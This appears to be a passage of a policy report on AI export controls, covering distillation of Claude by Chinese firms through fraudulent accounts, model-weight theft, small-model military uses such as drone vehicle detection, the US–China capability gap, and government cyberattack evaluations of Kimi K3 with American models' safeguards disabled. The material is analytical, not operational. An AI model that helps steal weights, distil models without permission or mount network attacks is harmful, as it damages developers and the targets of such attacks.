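American companies say that Chinese competitors have done this to their models without permission. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Export controls on hardware cannot stop this because the answers are ordinary text. The model's owner can block suspicious accounts and hide the model's step-by-step reasoning, which is the most useful part to imitate. A distilled model usually remains weaker than the original, so distillation is better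 for catching up than for taking the lead.

Anyone who steals a model's weights gets the whole model. A trillion parameters in 8-bit format make a one-terabyte file, which takes a little over two hours to copy at one gigabit a second. In 2023, Meta gave its first Llama model only to approved researchers, but within about a week someone had posted the weights for anyone to download. Developers can protect themselves with better security, such as limits on how much data can leave a building. If that fails, the thief avoids the entire cost of training and needs chips only to run the model.

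### Military uses that need few chips

Many weapons use small models. Suppose a drone's camera takes 30 pictures a second, and a program that finds vehicles in them performs 80 billion operations on each, or 2.4 trillion a second. If the program runs in 8-bit format on a chip that sustains a fifth of its peak speed, the chip needs a TPP of about 100. The lowest threshold for AI processors in 3A090 is 1,600, and for chips not meant for data centers it is 4,800.

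Training the program on 100,000 photographs, going through the set 300 times, would require roughly 7 × 10¹⁸ operations, which one RTX 4080 gaming card could do in about a day and a half. Collecting suitable pictures of military vehicles would probably be harder than getting the card. Ukraine's military intelligence reported in 2025 that a Russian attack drone, the V2U, used a small Nvidia Jetson computer. Sanctions prohibit selling such computers to Russia, but the performance thresholds for AI chips were never meant to cover a part that weak.

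Small language models can be useful to a military too. In 2024, researchers connected with the Chinese army described ChatBIT, a tool for gathering military intelligence. They built it on an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters, which fits on a single gaming graphics card if its weights are stored at lower precision.

Other military work does need large amounts of computing. An intelligence agency might want to analyze millions of intercepted calls a day or run thousands of AI agents that search for software flaws. Chip controls can limit this work, although a government can give its military priority over commercial users.

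### How far behind Chinese models are

Estimates of the gap between the best American and Chinese models mostly fall between four and nine months. In January 2026, Epoch AI used its index of general capability to calculate that Chinese models had trailed the frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap seemed smaller in July, when Moonshot introduced K3. *Kinas AI-utvecklare knappar in* (Stenlund, 2026) put it at four months. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reported that some analysts thought K3 could narrow it to weeks.

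Tests of hacking ability give a second measure. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how British and American government testers had K3 attack a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, just over halfway, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had reported in March that the best public models of early 2026 could also complete just over half of a simulated attack on a company. If the two tests were similar, K3 was four to six months behind.

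| Measure | Date | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's capability index, average since 2023 | January 2026 | 7 months |
| Overall estimate, Stenlund | July 2026 | 4 months |
| Simulated network attack, inferred from Woodward and Rogoyski | July 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| Forecast, Ahmed | November 2026 | Up to 9 months |

The last row comes from *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026), which lists export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the pressures on Chinese developers. It is a forecast, and the November rule is too recent to have affected many released models.

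Scores can make the gap look larger or smaller than it does when measured in months. In October the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported that the best Chinese models were only about 3 percent behind in performance, the smallest difference on record. But models a few points apart can differ greatly on hard problems. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that K3 scored 32.2 percent in a test of building attacks on a browser component, while the top American models averaged 76.2. K3 never managed the most serious kind of attack in 41 attempts, whereas the best American models averaged about 20 successes. The testers had turned off the American models' safeguards, so the comparison shows what the models could do rather than what ordinary customers could get from them.

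### Controlling the models themselves

The United States has also tried to control models directly. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created entry 4E091 to cover the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have needed a license to export these weights to much of the world, but not to publish them openly. BIS never enforced the entry and removed it in November 2026, as Morrison Foerster notes.

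Efficiency gains would have made 4E091 less useful over time. If training efficiency improved sixfold each year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train when BIS created the entry would have taken fewer than 4 × 10²⁴ when BIS removed it. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models would have fallen below the threshold. McCandlish makes the same criticism of California's AI safety law, SB 53, which also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the regulatory threshold to 10²⁵, a change it expects would affect its own models more than most competitors'. At a sixfold annual gain, that tenfold reduction offsets about 15 months of progress. McCandlish therefore also wants regulators to consider what a model can do and how fast AI is accelerating research, according to IT之家.

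In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain licenses before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners in the United States. The company had no quick way to separate foreign users from American ones, so it turned the models off for everyone. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. Woodward and Rogoyski attribute the order to concern about the models' hacking abilities. The number of operations used to train a model, which some controls limit, is only an indirect measure of those abilities.

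Such an order takes effect much faster than a chip control, because the developer runs the model on its own servers and can switch it off within days. It also works even if the model took few operations to train. But Commerce has to know which models are dangerous, and it cannot withdraw weights that someone has already downloaded or stolen. Chinese models are also a problem, since Moonshot introduced K3 only weeks after the order. Woodward and Rogoyski advise countries that depend on foreign AI to keep open models as a backup in case Washington cuts them off again. Many countries that follow this advice will probably use Chinese models.
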